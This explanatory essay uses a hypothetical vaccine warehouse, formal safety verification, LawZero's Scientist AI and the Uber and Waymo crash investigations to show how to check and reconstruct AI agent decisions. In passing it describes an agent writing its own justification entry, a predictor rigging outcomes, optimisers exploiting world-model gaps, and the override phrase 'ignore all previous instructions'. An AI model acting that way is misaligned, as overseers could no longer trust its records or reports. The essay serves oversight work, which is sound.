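Designers disagree about what to do with an agent that might not follow its record. One option is to give the record less weight and read the internal state instead. Herrmann and Levinstein argue for looking inside because a language model's behavior offers limited evidence about its beliefs, while researchers can inspect, edit and reset everything in the network. They hope this will help detect deception, as well as justifications that differ from the model's real reasons. (A related idea, training a separate predictor to be honest, belongs with the checking of plans in advance.)

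The warehouse could use a probe as an alarm that sounds when the activations indicate "too warm" but the record contains "cold". However, a company that rents a closed model cannot read its activations. In the three cases where the grid agent walked into a wall, its answers about the wall were correct, so an alarm that compared those answers with an accurate record would not have sounded.

Supporters of statistical testing can reply that warehouse operators care about what the agent does, and that interventions measure this with any model. Testing suits work that nobody can reduce to fixed conditions, such as deciding which of 40 problems to investigate first. Its results are averages, though, and a new version of the model or prompt can make them outdated.

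The strictest approach is to withhold the history from the model, as *Belief-State Engine* does, so that the agent has no alternative to the record. The agent then loses whatever the record leaves out, as the agents in the *ABBEL* tests did. Withholding the history also doesn't force the model to use the record's contents, as the results with ReasoningBank show.

For a few important actions, ordinary software can enforce the condition directly. The program that releases trucks can block a release unless the record contains an active entry that the batch is fit. This restores the guarantee of a PRS precondition where it matters most, without constraining the language model elsewhere. A missing entry always stops the truck, but when a truck does leave, the entry may not be the reason.

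This check is of little use if the agent can write the entry itself. A model that has already decided to ship could add "Batch 13 is fit" as a step towards releasing the truck. It could do this without intending to deceive anyone, since the grid agent's preference usually settled hundreds of tokens before its text committed to a move. The warehouse should therefore use separate software to derive the entry from the temperature readings and the 8 °C rule, and let the agent read the entry but not change it.

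## Checking plans in advance against an explicit world model

A program that releases a truck only if the record contains "Batch 13 is fit" checks only the batch's current condition. Predicting whether the batch will still be fit after a day in a store whose cooling might fail also requires a world model, which describes how states change. Several safety proposals would have software test each plan in a human-inspectable world model before an AI system carries out the plan.

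### A model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, defined a family of such proposals. A guaranteed safe system has three parts besides the AI itself:

- The world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier checks the AI, or one of its plans, against the specification. It produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of a violation, that others can audit.

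Without a world model, a verifier can only check the outputs themselves, such as whether a release order names a real batch. The world model connects the order to what happens to the medicine. The AI can still be an opaque neural network, because the guarantee covers the plan, not how the AI arrived at it.

Dalrymple and colleagues consider the alternative, testing, inadequate for high-stakes systems. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, but users found ways around its safety precautions within a day. A proof covers every case the world model allows, including those no tester tried.

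The plan is guaranteed to satisfy the specification only if the world behaves as the model describes and the starting state is correct. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that even a perfect model of physics could not establish whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone. In the warehouse, the starting facts come from the belief record.

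The specification can be wrong too. "The batch stays below 8 °C" stands in for "the batch stays fit for use", but a plan that freezes the batch satisfies the first condition even though freezing ruins many vaccines. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that such stand-ins can work well in ordinary situations and fail once an AI optimizes for them.

### A bound for one day in the cold store

Suppose Batch 13 must spend 24 hours in the cold store before it leaves. The specification is that the agent never ships a batch that reached 8 °C during those hours. The agent plans to take a reading at the start of each hour and ship the batch only if every reading is 6 °C or lower. The engineers' world model has two rules:

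- The sensor's reading is within 1 °C of the true temperature.
- The store warms by less than 1 °C in an hour, even if the cooling stops.

If a reading is 6 °C or lower, the true temperature is at most 7 °C, so it stays below 8 °C until the next reading. This holds for each of the 24 hours, so any batch the agent ships under this plan has stayed below 8 °C.

In practice, workers sometimes leave the door open, and the store then warms faster than the second rule allows. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to account for such errors. If the model is wrong in each step with a probability of at most ε, a plan that provably works in the model for n steps will work in the real world with a probability of at least

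(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.0001 per hour, this is 0.9999²⁴, or about 0.9976. The risk is at most 0.24%, which is below the 0.5% limit the warehouse used earlier for shipping.

The bound weakens as plans get longer. Over a year (8,760 hours), the same ε guarantees only a 42% chance of success. To guarantee a 99% chance, the engineers would need a model that is wrong no more than about once a century.

The engineers were thinking of doors when they chose 0.0001. Suppose there is also a 2% chance that the sensor is out of calibration for the whole day. A faulty sensor can read 5 °C in a store at 11 °C, so the first rule is false on those days. The risk could then be as high as 2.24%, about nine times the certified figure. Every step of the proof still follows from the rules, so rechecking the proof would not reveal the problem. (A belief state calculated from a model without sensor faults goes wrong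 in the same way.)

If an engineer adds sensor faults to the world model, the proof fails, and a verifier can return the faulty sensor as a counterexample. The engineer might then require a second thermometer to agree with the first. If each is faulty on 2% of days, independently of the other, both are faulty on 0.04% of days and the total risk is at most 0.28%. Dalrymple and colleagues describe the same calculation for redundant components. But independence is another assumption, and it would be false if the thermometers shared a reference instrument.

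### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of obtaining a world model by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The cold-store examples are illustrative.

| Level | World model | In the cold store |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions are implicit in the training data and the AI's design | An agent trained on past shipments |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can read | A neural network that predicts tomorrow's temperatures |
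| 2 | A learned distribution over causal models, tested against models that people wrote | Software weighs many theories of how the store warms, and engineers check that it gives theirs enough weight |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Engineers review every rule about doors, cooling and sensors |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws | Warming rates derived from the physics of heat |
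| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | "The program never releases a truck without an active entry", whatever the temperature |

Level 5 is the safest because it assumes nothing about the world, but it can only cover properties that hold however the world behaves. It can therefore cover a rule about the release program but not one about the temperature of the medicine.

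Engineers already write world models by hand for aircraft controllers. For more complicated environments, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having language models write the world model as a readable program, or learning a distribution over possible models from data. A system can also combine stronger and weaker models, such as well-understood physics for the cooling unit and a much weaker model for the truck driver.

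### Perception that a guard can check

The starting state is a particular problem for machines that learn about their surroundings from cameras. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) use self-driving cars as their example in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*. Machine-learning software turns images into an explicit model of the road, other vehicles and pedestrians. An action system then proposes a maneuver. Before the car carries it out, a separate guard simulates the maneuver in the model and blocks it if the result is unsafe.

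Engineers can build the guard with traditional methods and understand it almost completely, even if the action system is a neural network. But if the perception software misses a pedestrian, the guard will allow a plan to drive through that spot. Bloomfield and Rushby argue from what they call the dependability perspective, which requires developers to understand nearly everything about how a critical system works. By that standard, nobody can give strong assurance for a world model built by learned perception.

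One proposal is to give the guard a simpler source of information. For example, automatic emergency braking, which US rules will require on new cars and light trucks by September 2029, needs only a basic sensor such as radar and a model of how vehicles move. Engineers can provide strong assurance for it in narrow conditions, such as forward collisions on highways below 80 mph. But the system is crude. It may brake hard when a gentle lane change would have been enough, and the car behind may then hit the braking car.

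A middle layer can make such braking less frequent. Suppose the main system identifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. A second learned system, with a simpler model, detects only an unknown obstacle and has the car change lanes early. Nobody can fully assure this layer either, but it only has to reduce how often the car needs the emergency brake.

For the longer term, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend using the explicit model to predict sensor readings, then adjusting the model to reduce the prediction error. A large error activates a slower process that reconsiders the situation. Most systems instead reason from an image back to the objects that caused it, which is difficult and error-prone. In the warehouse, the model might predict that the store will warm while the door is open, so a sensor stuck at 5 °C would soon produce a large error. A sensor that always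 reads six degrees too low would be harder to catch, because its readings would still rise and fall roughly as predicted.

### Scientist AI

LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025, wants to use a learned predictor as the guard. In LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the main component is the Predictor, which takes a statement such as "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and returns the probability that it is true. Dalrymple and colleagues cite earlier work by Bengio for an approach of this kind, which they place at level 2.

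Language models learn from text that mixes facts with opinions, mistakes and lies. LawZero would first sort this material into two kinds of record. Direct measurements, the results of running code, and mathematical proofs count as factual statements. Nearly everything else becomes a record that someone said something. A supplier's email would enter the data as "The supplier wrote on Monday that Batch 13 stayed below 8 °C". That the batch stayed below 8 °C is a separate statement, and the Predictor has to estimate its probability from all the evidence. An email containing "ignore all previous instructions" would be recorded only as something someone wrote.

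In the warehouse, the factual statement should be "the sensor reported 5 °C", so that the Predictor can still doubt the temperature.

A second component, the Explainer, proposes statements that might account for the evidence, such as "the supplier's truck broke down". The Predictor estimates how likely each one is to be true and uses those estimates in its answer. People can read these statements and their probabilities, but a neural network calculates the probabilities.

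Before releasing an answer, ordinary software asks the Predictor how much the release would raise the chance of some harm that the designers have specified. The measure is the difference in log-odds:

Δ = logit P(harm | release) − logit P(harm | withhold), where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p))

If Δ reaches a set threshold, the software withholds the answer. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, but it also estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the user receives only "noprediction". In the warehouse, the software could compare shipping a batch with holding it in the same way. The formula assumes that withholding is the cautious choice, which may be false if patients are waiting for insulin.

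#### The safety argument of July 2026

A predictor that can influence events might make its predictions come true. LawZero gives the example of a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose and then plays badly on purpose. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes to remove the incentive to do this through consequence-invariant training, which scores the Predictor on how well its probabilities fit a fixed set of data, and never on what happened because of its answers.

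Training might still produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. The paper calls a Predictor dangerous if using it, even with the guard in place, would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than an acceptable amount. Its main theorem groups all possible Predictors by their loss, which measures how far their answers are from those of an ideal Bayesian reasoner with the same data. The theorem then gives a bound:

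P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, when the network's weights are random. C is the largest factor by which training multiplies the share in any group. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a billion.

The proof takes a few lines, because the overall probability is an average across the groups. Showing that C and R are small is difficult. Bengio and colleagues argue that they are but don't prove it for any specific threat, and neither number can be calculated directly in practice.

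Their argument about R is that serious harm would require many coordinated errors. They imagine a chatbot that gradually damages the mental health of 100 users, with 100 critical messages to each. The guard would have to misjudge all 10,000 messages. If 1% of Predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The paper presents this only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. But a network that had learned to underestimate one kind of danger could make all 10,000 errors for that one reason.

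C should be small because consequence-invariant training gives no reward for causing harm. Dangerous Predictors could still share some feature that training favors for other reasons. Bengio and colleagues suggest looking for dangerous Predictors among those with similar losses. This search could refute the claim that R is small if it turned up many of them, but it could not prove the claim.

The argument also does not cover deliberate misuse, larger agents that use the Predictor as a component, or honest mistakes, such as shipping one spoiled batch from the warehouse because of a bad sensor. The theorem judges harm by what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the available data, so it does not protect against dangers the data do not reveal. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, describes it as a formal case that rests on assumptions rather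 than an absolute guarantee.

### Whether anyone can model an open-ended world

The two-rule model of the cold store covers only one room. A plan to deliver insulin also depends on traffic, whether the driver leaves the truck in the sun, and how long a pharmacist leaves the box on a counter. Worden objects that AI's unforeseen consequences affect human society as much as the physical world, so a model meant to block harmful actions must also predict how people will behave.

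Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a model of human behavior is unlikely to be both readable and highly accurate. They would have the world model list a range of things a driver might do, rather than predict what the driver will do, and require the plan to be safe for all of them. This works if the range is modest, such as any stop of up to 30 minutes. If the driver might do anything at all, no delivery plan will pass, so the designer has to exclude some behaviors. Each exclusion is an assumption that may be false.

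They also argue that accurate world models must be possible if AI can seriously threaten humanity, because such an AI would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, which requires accurate predictions of the world. But the AI's predictions might come from a network that nobody can read. It would also need to predict only the results of its own plan, while a verifier needs a model that is accurate for every plan the AI might propose.

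Their most general reply is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This helps because an engineer who reads "the sensor is within 1 °C" can ask how anyone knows, but it doesn't help with assumptions that nobody thought to write down. A trial shipment with a temperature logger in the box might reveal one of those, so a warehouse that has a proof still has a reason to run tests.

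Choosing plans with a model also makes the model's errors more dangerous. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learned world models, notes that optimization can favor actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically. Suppose 50 delivery routes each have a 2% risk of overheating, but the model's estimates range from 0.5% to 4%. An agent that picks the route with the lowest estimate will choose one rated at a quarter of its true risk. The ε in the warehouse bound has the same weakness if engineers measured it on routine plans. An agent that searches thousands of plans for one that passes may find one that passes only because of a gap in the model. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend models that exaggerate possible dangers where feasible. This offers some protection, but it also makes the verifier reject some safe plans.

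### What people would still have to review

A proof about a complex plan could be far too long for anyone to read. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, nobody needs to read it, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. A few hundred lines of human-written code can do the checking, and people can review that code instead.

People still need to review the world model and the specification. To show why this is hard, Worden describes a program that multiplies by looking up answers in an enormous table. It might pass 120 tests, but without a simple theory of how the table works, nobody can be confident that it will get the next multiplication right. A world model with millions of learned rules would be no easier to trust. Worden therefore wants world models to use conventional software or symbolic AI instead of neural networks.

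Building a large model in layers can make it easier to review, much as scientists describe a fluid in terms of molecules and molecules in terms of atoms. Each expert could then check one layer and how it connects to the next. Software could also direct reviewers to the parts that matter most. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), a plan for a British research program, proposes tools that look for edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, as well as databases that accept certain entries only with a proof. Such a database could reject the entry "Batch 13 is fit" unless it came with a valid proof, but that proof would still assume the temperature readings were correct.

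Ammann also wants software to monitor, while a system is running, whether new observations fit the world model. This could detect a door that stays open too long, but not every miscalibrated sensor.

### ARIA's change of direction

The program belongs to the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder. The program's first plan, from early 2024, was to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through "gatekeepers", systems that verify the AI's outputs before they take effect.

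In November 2025, ARIA announced in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* that it had stopped choosing a team to develop specialized AI for this purpose, shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple, who directed the program, had expected that ARIA would probably not select any applicant. General-purpose models had improved faster than expected and seemed likely to gain many of the necessary abilities without ARIA's help.

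The program moved the £18 million it had set aside for this work into open-source tools for modeling and proof. According to Ammann, it also changed direction because timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. Its new focus was making society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. ARIA expected work on information technology to give faster feedback than work on physical systems.

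These reasons concern the pace of AI and the state of politics, and are not evidence that world models failed when tried. But the program will now produce its first results mainly in software, where engineers can specify much more of the environment than in a warehouse. Ammann lists vaccine and drug supply chains among the possible applications. The program is due to end in late 2027.

### What engineers have demonstrated

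The best precedent comes from HACMS, a program run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Its engineers used formally verified software components, including a small operating-system core called seL4, in real vehicles. According to Ammann, these components withstood sustained attacks by security testers, including on a crewed helicopter. The work such proofs require has historically grown steeply with the size of the system, and ARIA hopes AI will solve this problem.

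Engineers also routinely write formal specifications for narrow physical tasks, such as keeping a robot from hitting things or a drone from leaving a safe region. Dalrymple and colleagues' more ambitious examples are still outlines. For a system that diagnoses diseases, they call for a model of the human body and relevant environmental factors but do not explain how to build one.

Scientist AI is at an earlier stage. Bengio and colleagues specify what sorting facts from reports must achieve but provide no finished method, and their paper contains no results from a trained Predictor. In November 2026, LawZero's research page listed mostly conceptual papers about the design. The one experiment listed there addressed a side question, whether language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters can detect artificial disturbances to their own activations. LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chip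 maker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the main components at scale. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that the first working products are planned for 2027.

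## Reconstructing a past decision from the record

A warehouse can check every plan in advance and still ship spoiled medicine if a sensor or the world model is wrong. Someone then has to work out what the agent believed when it released the truck, and whether the fault lay in the evidence, the record, the rules or the agent's choice. Few published cases go into that much detail, and the most detailed one involves a car.

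On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing with an experimental driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the crash, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), includes a table of how, in the seconds before the impact, the system classified the woman and predicted her path.

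### The last 5.6 seconds

The system detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", and then predicted the object's path, based partly on the usual goal of that class. A vehicle in a lane, for example, will probably continue along the lane. The system assigned no goal to "other" objects, so it treated them as standing still. The prediction also depended on the object's tracking history, the places where the system had already detected it. Whenever the object's class changed, the system stopped using the earlier history.

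| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path | Tracking history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None; not in the car's way | First detection |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, like all later rows) | Standing still; not in the car's way | None; treated as a new object |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still; not in the car's way | Lost |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the left lane, next to the car | In use |
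| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between standing still and along the left lane | Lost at each change |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still; not in the car's way | Lost |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane, next to the car | In use |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's way | Lost |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way | Lost |

The woman was walking across the road the whole time. The sensors kept detecting her, but the system repeatedly discarded the earlier positions that would have shown she was crossing. When it kept the same classification long enough to use some history, it combined a fraction of a second of movement with the goal it assumed for a vehicle or bicycle, and predicted that she would travel along the next lane.

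At 1.5 seconds, the system planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds that plan no longer worked, and avoiding her would have required harder braking than Uber allowed. The system then suppressed braking for one second so that it could recheck the hazard or the operator could take over. Uber had added this delay because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently. The operator received no alert when the delay began.

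When the second was over, the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an unavoidable collision less severe. The operator had spent most of the last six seconds looking down towards her phone. She took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

Besides the one-second delay, Uber's limits on automatic braking were an obstacle. Uber capped braking at 7 m/s² and let it increase by at most 5 m/s² each second, so reaching full braking would have taken 1.4 seconds. Braking within those limits 1.2 seconds before impact would have reduced the car's speed by only about 8 mph. To stop in time within the same limits, the system would have needed to predict the woman's path correctly about 2.1 seconds before impact.

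### What investigators could establish

The log showed that the car first detected her from about 350 feet away and reported no sensor failures. This ruled out the simplest explanation, that the car had failed to detect her. She becomes visible in the forward camera's video only about two seconds before the collision, so someone with the video alone might have concluded that the system had no time to react.

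Records from other devices let the NTSB check the operator's account. She said she had been using the driving system's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed no interaction at that time, and a streaming service's records showed that her phone had been playing a television program throughout the trip. The NTSB gave her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators among the contributing factors.

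The published log does not show why the system chose the wrong classes. According to the NTSB, the system never classified the woman as a pedestrian because she was not at a crosswalk and the design did not account for jaywalking. But the same report states that the system could classify people away from crosswalks as pedestrians, and lacked only a goal for them. The missing goal would explain a bad prediction better than it would explain a wrong class. The table also lists one class at a time without a confidence figure, so a reader cannot tell whether "pedestrian" was ever a close second.

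Because of a short communication delay, the data also do not show whether the car had started to slow down under the system's plan before the operator took the wheel.

The investigators also depended on the company they were investigating. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a factual report from the same investigation, Uber supplied a summary of the relevant data and, on request, a playback of the sensor information. Volvo's recorders confirmed the car's speed and movement but did not contain Uber's classifications. The report also shows why a reviewer should keep the original rows. Its table lists the first class as "vehicle", but its text says "other", perhaps because the writer was thinking of the first lidar classification.

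None of the NTSB's six recommendations concerns recorded data. In the closest one, the NTSB asks the federal car-safety regulator to require every company testing such systems on public roads to submit a safety self-assessment. Data recording is one of the 12 topics in the regulator's guidance for these assessments. Uber had recorded a lot of data, so the NTSB had less reason to ask for better logs than in most cases.

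After the crash, Uber changed the system so that it keeps an object's history when its class changes, allows for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk, and no longer suppresses braking in an emergency.

### A review in four steps

The same kind of investigation can work for a belief record:

1. Recover the record as of the decision, using an as-of query, along with the entries that the agent's search actually returned.
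2. Compare the record with the evidence then available. This means every observation that had reached the organization by that time, including any the writer ignored.
3. Compare both with what was true, as far as later evidence allows.
4. Test whether the action followed from the record under the rules then in force.

For the shipment of Batch 12, the first step returns the entry that the batch was fit, with a confidence of 0.95. The 5 °C temperature entry and the 8 °C rule supported that entry, and the record also listed the sensor as accurate.

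The evidence available on Tuesday was Monday's reading and the cooling unit's signal that it was running. The engineers did not report the fault until Wednesday, so the record agreed with the evidence.

The third step shows that the sensor had been out of calibration since Sunday. The true temperature is still unknown, but the reviewer can identify the fault without it, because a reading from a faulty sensor is poor evidence even if it happens to be right. The fourth step shows that the action was consistent with the record, since the rule allowed the agent to ship a fit batch, so the reviewer can classify the shipment as a case of bad evidence. The tests of reliance address whether the entry caused the action.

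A few changes to the story would produce different faults, each with its own remedy:

| Fault | What the review would find | What to fix |
|---|---|---|
| Bad evidence | The record matched a reading from a faulty sensor | Calibration, or a second thermometer |
| Faulty writing | The sensor reported 11 °C, but the writer recorded 5 °C | The writer, and checks on new entries |
| Late revision | The engineers' report arrived at 8:00 on Tuesday, the truck left at 10:00, and the record changed at 14:00 | How quickly reports reach the record |
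| Bad rule | The record correctly showed that the batch had frozen, but the rule set only an upper limit | The rule |
| Action against the record | The record listed the batch as unfit, and the agent shipped it anyway | The link between the record and the truck's release |

To identify a late revision, a reviewer needs to know when each observation arrived. Transaction time shows only when the record changed. If the record changed at 14:00, the observation may have arrived a minute earlier or been in an inbox since Monday.

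One decision can involve several faults. In Tempe, the sensor data were good enough to track the woman, but the software misclassified her and predicted the wrong paths, so it wrote errors into the record. Those errors were also the main reason the correct prediction came late. The limits on emergency braking were a bad rule, at least for a car whose only backup was an inattentive operator. The log contains no sign that the car acted against its record, since its design explains what it did after each prediction. An investigation that stopped at the first fault would have left the braking rule in place.

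### Two ways to pass a school bus

As of April 2026, the NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* listed only two completed investigations of crashes involving such systems. One concerned a slow-moving shuttle in Las Vegas. Two other investigations, both about the driverless-taxi company Waymo, were still open.

The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident in Austin, Texas, on January 12, 2026. An empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car's software then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed it, and nobody was hurt.

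This exchange is a small part of a belief record, showing the question, the source and the answer, which was false. The preliminary account does not include how the software had classified the bus before it asked, or how much weight it gave to the reply, so it is unclear whether the software lacked good evidence of its own or had good evidence that the wrong answer overrode. The NTSB has not determined the cause. Its account of the other open case, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), gives the car's speed before it hit a child in Santa Monica, California, but no classifications.

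Waymo had already recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars sometimes passed school buses, though for a different reason. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the US car-safety regulator, describes cars that stopped for a bus and then set off again before its signals had ended. Waymo had designed its system to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. A passage of the filing quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* explains that a car could set off early when the system determined that it might be impeding the bus. Whether or not that conclusion was right, the rule should have kept the car in place until the signals ended.

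The two faults look the same from the street. Changing the rule about priority vehicles would not help if the January car moved because a person gave it a wrong answer. According to the NHTSA filing, all the affected cars had received the new software by December 10, a month before the Austin incident. In November 2026, the regulator began a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Chen (2026), in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, describes it as an inquiry into whether the recall worked. A count of passed buses could show that the violations had continued, but investigators would need the recorded beliefs and rules to find out whether the cause was the same.

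### Judging by what was known

Anyone who reviews Tuesday's shipment after Wednesday already knows about the sensor. People who know an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was. Reviewers usually guard against this by asking whether the action was justified given what was known at the time.

By this standard, a justified decision can still end badly. Even when the risk is well below the warehouse's limit, a few shipments will come from a warm store without anyone making a mistake. If an agent ships without checking anything, most of its shipments will also be fine, but that does not justify its decisions.

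The NTSB was similarly careful in judging what an attentive operator could have done. The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the car was then at the end of a curve, where drivers don't usually look beyond their own lane. The investigators therefore also worked from the moment the car reached the straight road, 3.9 seconds before impact. The car would have stopped in time if the operator had braked as hard as possible within the next 1.9 seconds. They concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond.

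"What was known" could mean only the entries that the agent's search returned, everything in the record, all the evidence the company held, or whatever the company could easily have found out. Under the narrowest reading, the decisions of an agent that never looks for problems are always justified.

The choice makes a large difference in Tempe, because Uber knew something important that its driving system did not take into account. The system acted on its predictions, and it had no goal to assign to a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. But Uber trained its operators to watch for such pedestrians, the operators reported meeting them, and the company's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. The NTSB concluded that Uber had not adequately managed a risk it should have anticipated.

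The warehouse should therefore judge the agent's choice separately from its own conduct. The record the agent had on Tuesday justified its choice. Whether the warehouse's conduct was justified depends on facts outside the record, such as whether the sensor was overdue for calibration and whether someone could have checked it in five minutes. To limit hindsight bias, the warehouse could mix the record as it stood on Tuesday with the records of several shipments that went well, and give them all to a reviewer who does not know what happened next.

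### Running the decision again

To find out what the agent would have done if one entry had been different, a reviewer can restore the agent's input from Tuesday, change "the sensor is accurate" to "the sensor is out of calibration", and run the decision again.

In the Tempe case, the companies varied the software and the pedestrian's movements instead. According to the NTSB's factual report, Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through a version of its software from September 2018. Uber reported that this version classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, predicted that she would cross, and started braking more than four seconds before that time.

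This replay used the real readings, so nobody had to guess what the sensors would have detected. But the new software contained many changes, so the result does not show how much any one of them contributed. A fairer test of the tracking-history error would have changed only that part of the software. A replay also becomes less realistic once the simulated car behaves differently from the real one, for example by braking, because the remaining readings come from places where it would no longer have been.

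Volvo ran 20 simulations of its own emergency braking, which Uber had switched off during automated driving. The simulations varied the woman's walking speed and crossing angle. The NTSB reports that the car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked ideally, so the true chance of avoiding her may have been lower.

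With a language-model agent, the reviewer has to run each version many times, as in the tests of reliance. If the agent ships Batch 12 far less often with the changed entry, the original entry probably caused Tuesday's decision, though the agent might have shipped the batch that day even with the changed entry. If the agent ships in only 55 of 100 runs with the original input, either Tuesday's decision could easily have gone the other way or the reconstruction is missing something.

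The model may also have changed. Companies that provide models over the internet update and retire them, and a replay on a newer model tests only the newer model. The warehouse should at least record the model's exact version and settings. If it runs an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, it can also keep a copy of the weights.

Missing context is the hardest limit to notice. A record may contain an entry that the agent's search never returned, so restoring the whole record could give the agent information it didn't have. The log therefore needs the exact text the model received, including instructions and the results of tool calls. Even that text may not be enough if the reviewer changes an entry and replays the decision. An agent that learns the sensor is out of calibration might ask for a reading from the second thermometer. If it didn't ask on Tuesday, the log contains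 no reading, and the reviewer has to supply one or end the replay there.

### What the law requires companies to log

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it after it goes on sale and while it is in use. Companies must generally keep the logs for at least six months. The EU has postponed these duties from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

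The article requires logs of events but not of the system's beliefs. Its most detailed rules cover systems that identify people from a distance, for example by their faces. Their logs must include when someone used the system, which database it searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. This preserves some of the evidence for a match, but the rules do not require a record of the system's confidence or the alternatives it considered.

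An agent that ships medicine is probably not on the EU AI Act's high-risk list. Even if it were, a log with "the sensor reported 5 °C" and "the agent released the truck" might satisfy Article 12 without recording that the agent believed the batch was fit. A log kept only for the Act's six-month minimum would also be gone by the time someone asked about the shipment a year later.

UN Regulation No. 157 covers cars that can keep themselves in a lane without the driver's constant attention. It requires a "data storage system for automated driving", which records when the system switches on or off, signals the driver to take over, starts or ends an emergency maneuver, detects a collision or has a serious failure. Each record includes the date, the time to the nearest second and, where relevant, a reason. The car must also store the software version in use, which helps with replaying events later.

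These records are designed mainly to show whether the driver or the system was in control. From such records alone, investigators of the Tempe crash could have learned that the system was on and that the operator took over at about the time of the collision. They would not have learned that the system had classified the pedestrian as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, or that it had repeatedly lost her tracking history.

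The law has reasons to require records of events rather than beliefs. Regulators can write one definition of an event such as "the driver took over" for every manufacturer, while many systems store nothing that corresponds to a belief. A duty to log beliefs might also lead companies to have a language model write plausible reasons after each action. A narrower duty would avoid this problem by requiring companies to keep any classifications, predictions or entries that a system already stores and its software uses to choose actions.

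For now, whether a reviewer can reconstruct a decision depends largely on what developers choose to log. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* found that agent logs seldom connect recorded sources and tool calls to the claims they support. With such a log, a reviewer could find Monday's request to the sensor and Tuesday's command to release the truck, but would have to guess how one led to the other. This makes it hard to tell whether the agent relied on bad evidence or acted contrary to its record.

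The survey also found few records that would reveal tampering. This matters in investigations because the company under review usually holds the log, as Uber did. The warehouse could meet most of these needs by having the program that releases trucks save a file for each shipment. The file would contain the exact input to the model, the model's version, the entries the program checked and their support, and the arrival time of each observation behind them. If the warehouse sent a hash of the file to an outsider the same day, it could later show that nobody had rewritten the file since.
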